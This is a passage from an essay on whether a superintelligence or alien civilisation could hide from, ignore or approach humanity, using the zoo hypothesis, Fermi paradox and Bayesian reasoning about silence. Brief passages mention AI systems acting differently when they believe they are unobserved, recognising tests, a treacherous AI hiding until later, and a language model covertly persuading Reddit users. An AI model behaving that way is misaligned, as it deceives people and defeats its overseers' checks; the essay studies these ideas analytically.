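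### Hiding for our sake

A mind could also hide without being afraid of us. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the extraterrestrials were, and the conflict between high estimates of their number and the lack of evidence for any is now called the Fermi paradox. *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), by the astronomer John Ball, proposes an answer in which extraterrestrial civilisations may be common but have set us aside in a kind of wilderness area or zoo and deliberately avoid contact.

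Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, explains why a far more advanced civilisation might want to hide from us. If it taught us everything it knew, we would have nothing left to discover, and Ball would rather do research than be a pupil for ever. He thinks both sides might benefit if we developed on our own. Hiding would then prevent damage to our development, rather than harm to the civilisation. That damage would not shrink as the civilisation became more advanced, and the civilisation might hide more carefully because contact would spoil more discoveries for us.

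Ball assumes that such a civilisation would know about us, because the Sun and the Earth are easy to see and any advanced civilisation would want to catalogue living planets. It would also need the patience to keep watching us. Nielsen, a strategic analyst, compares a million-year-old civilisation with our own, which is about ten thousand years old. Watching our whole history would take one percent of its lifetime, and people already run scientific observations that have lasted more than a century, or one percent of our civilisation's age. Nielsen also cautions against assuming that extraterrestrials have human motives, and a wish to protect wildlife is one.

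A single civilisation could enforce its own rule, but if the galaxy held many, all of them would have to obey it. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII* describes the astrophysicist Duncan Forgan's objections that the galaxy is too large, and light too slow, for anyone to impose one policy everywhere, and that civilisations would more likely form cliques with different aims. One dissenting group with a spacecraft could end the zoo. If a hundred civilisations each had a 99 percent chance of obeying the rule, independently of the others, the chance that all of them obeyed would be about 37 percent.

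We might also be able to detect the zoo. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) reports one critic's argument that a zoo needs zookeepers and that its inhabitants would detect them. Keepers stationed further away would need more energy to reach us, so distance would not hide them. They would also have to stay hidden for as long as mountains take to form, although Centauri Dreams suggests that they might set up the zoo only once a species had become interesting. Ball supposes that they have the technology to stay hidden, which is easier to believe of a few quiet instruments than of a fleet guarding a whole region of space.

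### Taking no notice of us

The Greek philosopher Epicurus gave an early account of minds far above ours that have no interest in us. In *Principal Doctrines*, he says that a perfectly happy and immortal being, by which he means a god, has no troubles and makes none for others. He thinks the gods feel neither anger nor partiality, because such feelings come from weakness. A being that wants nothing from us and that we cannot hurt has no reason to help or punish us.

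A superintelligence might be as uninterested in people as Epicurus's gods, but less harmless. Those gods already have everything they need, whereas a mind that wanted energy and matter might take them from places where people live, much as builders pour concrete over an ants' nest without being angry with the ants. Indifference here means only that the mind doesn't care whether we notice it, and its effects on us could still be enormous.

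Ball (1985) distinguishes being ignored from being in a zoo. He thinks it quite likely that other civilisations know about us and don't care, since we are no threat and have nothing they want. He adds that the idea is unpopular because people like to feel important.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, uses a similar idea to explain the Fermi paradox. The paper starts from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which stars form, the chances of each step from a star to a technological civilisation, and the number of years such a civilisation lasts. Nobody knows most of these values, so De Visscher drew them at random from wide ranges 100,000 times. For the main calculation, De Visscher assumed that a species is less likely to build an AI that can communicate between stars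 than to gain that ability itself, but that the AI typically lasts a million years instead of a thousand.

AI dominated the galaxy in 48 percent of the runs and biological intelligence in 16 percent. The remaining 36 percent contained neither. These figures depend on how one counts. De Visscher classed the galaxy as AI-dominated whenever it contained an AI, however many biological civilisations there were, because AI would spread much faster. The figures also depend on how easily life is assumed to begin. Under a much more pessimistic assumption, the galaxy was empty in about 95 percent of the runs.

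De Visscher thinks an AI that found us would probably consider us "neither a threat nor a resource", and so would ignore us or study us out of scientific interest. It would not try to hide, but it would use its resources efficiently, and detectable signs are often waste. For instance, any part of a radio message that misses the receiver is lost energy. The AI would also spread its activity thinly instead of concentrating it where we might see it. De Visscher expects such AIs to merge when they meet, leaving no dissenters, so Forgan's objection would not apply.

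The two halves of this argument conflict somewhat, because the calculation counts detectable intelligences, while the explanation for the silence we observe is that they are so hard to detect. Efficiency also reduces stray signals more than it reduces heat, so a large mind should still have shown up in the infrared searches unless its heat was spread very thinly.

Other indifferent minds might leave plenty of traces. The astronomer Martin Rees suggests in The Conversation that a successful search for extraterrestrial intelligence might detect a by-product, or even a malfunction, of a machine far beyond our comprehension. We would then have the evidence but might not recognise it.

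A mind that hides from us should leave few traces, while an indifferent one should leave plain traces that we may fail to interpret, unless saving resources happens to remove them. To tell the two apart, an observer could vary whether anybody seems to be watching. The hiding mind should leave fewer traces when it thinks people are looking, and the indifferent one should carry on as before. Testers can try this on AI systems by comparing what a system does when it believes its actions are recorded with what it does when it believes they aren't. The method would work less well on a mind that was good at recognising tests, and astronomers couldn't use it with a survey whose plans are already published, because they couldn't hide that they were watching.

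### Reasons to make contact

A mind might reveal itself because it wants something from us. People who doubt this often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do many useful things for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks and chasing other insects off crops, and that we couldn't get any of this by killing them. Grace therefore rejects the doubters' explanation for the lack of trade, which is that ants have nothing we want or that we could simply take it.

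She estimates what the ants' labour would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which would cost about $3 in sugar. She allows $5 in case they want more than they need to live on. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which she thinks is more than falls on the floor of a small cafeteria. So the ants could clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for ants not to be worth hiring for the places that people can't reach.

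Grace thinks the real obstacle to trading with ants is that we can't communicate with them. We can't tell ants what we want or promise them something in return, and an ant might not remember a bargain it made five minutes ago. Even a very simple agreement would help. If the ants in a house knew they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving, both sides would be better off. A superintelligence could presumably communicate with us, so we would differ from ants in this respect. It might have many ideas we couldn't understand, but it could offer us a simple bargain without using those ideas.

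She concedes that we may eventually have less to offer an AI than ants have to offer us, because ants can do things that we can't, whereas an AI may eventually do everything that people do. But it might become very powerful long before then and still find people useful for some jobs. De Visscher suggests that if we developed an AI whose methods differed enough from those of an extraterrestrial AI, the extraterrestrial AI might want to learn from ours, and might ignore us until then.

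These arguments give a mind a reason to deal with us, but it could often do so without letting us know what it was. The Reddit users who changed their minds after reading a language model's comments thought they were talking to people. A superintelligence might not need to speak to us at all. Grace notes that farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400. The farmers did this without negotiating, by using what ants do anyway. A superintelligence could similarly get people's help by changing prices or making some research easier. It would need us to know of it only if it wanted something people would give only to someone they recognised, such as informed consent, political rights or company.

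### What follows from noticing nothing

Suppose people have looked for a superintelligence and found none. In 1984 the philosopher Stephen Wykstra, writing about God, worked out when such a failure supports the conclusion that there is nothing to find. William Rowe had argued that some suffering serves no greater good, because even after much thought nobody can see what good it would serve. His best-known example is a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra called Rowe's reasoning a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

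Wykstra's condition is that "I see none" supports "there is none" only if we would probably see one if it were there. Someone who opens a fridge and sees no milk can conclude that there isn't any. A doctor who drops a needle, looks at it and sees no bacteria can't conclude that it is clean, because it would look the same with bacteria on it. Wykstra thought that we are in the doctor's position when we look for God's reasons, much as a baby can't judge its parents' plans.

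Perrine, in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*, restates the condition in terms of probability. He calls evidence strong if it can take someone from even odds or less to 99 percent confidence. Silence can be strong evidence that something is absent only if silence would be less than 50 percent likely with that thing present. This is only a minimum requirement, because if silence were certain without the thing and 50 percent likely with it, someone who began at even odds would become only 67 percent confident that it was absent. They would reach 99 percent only if silence were no more than about 1 percent likely with the thing present.

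Weaker evidence is still evidence. Perrine gives the example of two people who each draw a card from the same pack. When one turns over the ace of spades, the chance that the other holds the eight of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 51. The ace is therefore evidence that the other person holds the eight of hearts, but it is too weak to rely on much.

One objection to Wykstra's condition is that good evidence can fail it. Someone who posts a letter has good reason to think it will arrive, but they would have the same evidence if it were going to get lost. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of skeptical theism*, defend the condition against an objection of this kind from Justin McBrayer. Stating the condition in probabilities seems to help. When no letter arrives, it is usually because nobody posted one, so if no letter is going to arrive, it is unlikely that one was posted. In the same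 way, an observer of silence has to consider every way in which a mind could be present, not just the one that seems closest to what they have seen.

To see how much this matters, suppose an observer starts with a 10 percent probability that a superintelligence is present, and that nobody would report one if it weren't. If *u* is the chance that a mind would go unnoticed, Bayes' rule gives

probability of a mind after silence = 0.10*u* ÷ (0.10*u* + 0.90)

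Suppose an observer starts with a 10 percent probability that such a mind is present, then notices nothing. If the mind would go unnoticed 95 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 0.095 ÷ 0.995, or about 9.5 percent, so the observer has learned almost nothing. If it would go unnoticed only 5 percent of the time, the probability falls to 0.005 ÷ 0.905, or about 0.6 percent, and the observer should be fairly confident that no such mind is there.

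Long silence may be more informative than short silence, but only if each year gives people a new chance to notice the mind. If they had an independent 5 percent chance of noticing it each year, it would stay unnoticed for 50 years about 8 percent of the time, and that much silence would reduce the probability that it exists from 10 percent to about 0.8 percent. But if people miss it because they lack the right concepts, they will probably miss it next year for the same reason, and 50 years of silence might be hardly more informative than one.

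The observer therefore needs a good estimate of *u*, which is possible only for some kinds of mind. Astronomers can estimate it for a Dyson sphere of a given size by adding simulated ones to their data. Recorded delays in noticing AI systems ran from days to months, which suggests that a week in which no one at an AI company notices anything proves little. No one can estimate *u* for a mind that works in ways we haven't imagined, because there is nothing to measure.

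The answer also depends on the mind's policy. The invented figures below show what happens when the same 10 percent is divided between minds with different policies.

| | Probability before | Chance of going unnoticed | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals itself | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Conceals itself | 4% | 99% | 4.1% |
| Ignores us | 4% | 80% | 3.3% |
| No such mind | 90% | 100% | 92.6% |

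If we detect no sign of such a mind, we can almost rule out one that would reveal itself. The probability of one that would ignore us falls slightly, and the probability of one that would hide stays about the same. An observer should therefore conclude that such a mind is less likely to exist than they had thought, but that if it does exist, it is probably hiding.

Rowe's side of the argument about God uses the same reasoning. If God had a good reason to allow the suffering, one might expect him to explain it or at least offer some comfort, so his silence would be evidence against his existence. Wykstra's allies reply that silence might also serve a good that we can't see. But the more a mind cares about us or wants our help, the more likely it is to get in touch, so the more its silence suggests that it doesn't exist. Silence is no evidence against the gods of Epicurus, because they would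 never have spoken to us.

Wykstra's condition also applies to people who have found a trace but can't see what it is for. A beginner who sees no point in many of a chess grandmaster's moves shouldn't conclude that they have none, and the scientists in *Solaris* shouldn't conclude that the ocean's structures are pointless. But the condition doesn't give them a reason to think the structures have a purpose, because most things with no visible purpose, such as the shapes of clouds, have no hidden one either.

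### Minds that nobody could notice

A natural objection to belief in a hidden superintelligence is that it can't be tested, because a believer can explain every failed search by saying that the superintelligence hides too well. Ball raised this problem in 1973. Universe Today quotes his view that the zoo hypothesis is "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable". If we found extraterrestrials, they would have failed to hide, but finding nothing is what he predicted.

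Whether the objection succeeds depends on how well the mind is supposed to hide. Zookeepers who sometimes make mistakes should eventually leave a trace, and so should a galaxy of civilisations if some of them might stop hiding. An efficient AI should still give off heat. In each case, silence is less likely if the mind exists than if it doesn't, so each failed search counts against the hypothesis at least a little. A treacherous AI may leave no trace in its behaviour for now, but the hypothesis predicts a very obvious one later. Waiting for that would be a poor test, so researchers have good reason to look for earlier signs inside the system.

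If a mind is defined so that nobody could ever notice it, silence is certain whether or not the mind exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and silence doesn't change the odds that the mind exists. A believer can rightly say that a perfect hider would produce exactly this silence, so silence doesn't refute the hypothesis. But it doesn't support the hypothesis either, because a world without the mind would be equally silent.

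People can make a mistake here by changing their hypothesis after a search fails. Suppose someone gives a superintelligence a 10 percent probability, with 9.9 percent for minds that a thorough search would find and 0.1 percent for a perfect hider. A thorough search finds nothing. The perfect hider's probability is now 0.001 ÷ 0.901, or about 0.11 percent. If this person keeps the 10 percent estimate and says the superintelligence must be hiding perfectly, they have made the perfect hider about a hundred times more probable without any evidence for it.

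Ball (1985) places hypotheses about civilisations that interfere in our affairs outside science. If someone might be altering the results of our experiments, we cannot rely on those results, including any that seem to show whether someone is altering them. He adds that a hypothesis can lie outside science and still be true. That is right, but a hypothesis that makes no difference to anything we could observe cannot help us predict or prepare for anything.

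Few minds would be undetectable by any means. A doctor who can't see bacteria on a needle could find them with a microscope, and people without microscopes would have been wrong to call the bacteria undetectable. If a claim about a hidden mind implies that a better instrument or a different question would reveal it, people can test the claim once they have the instrument or think of the question.
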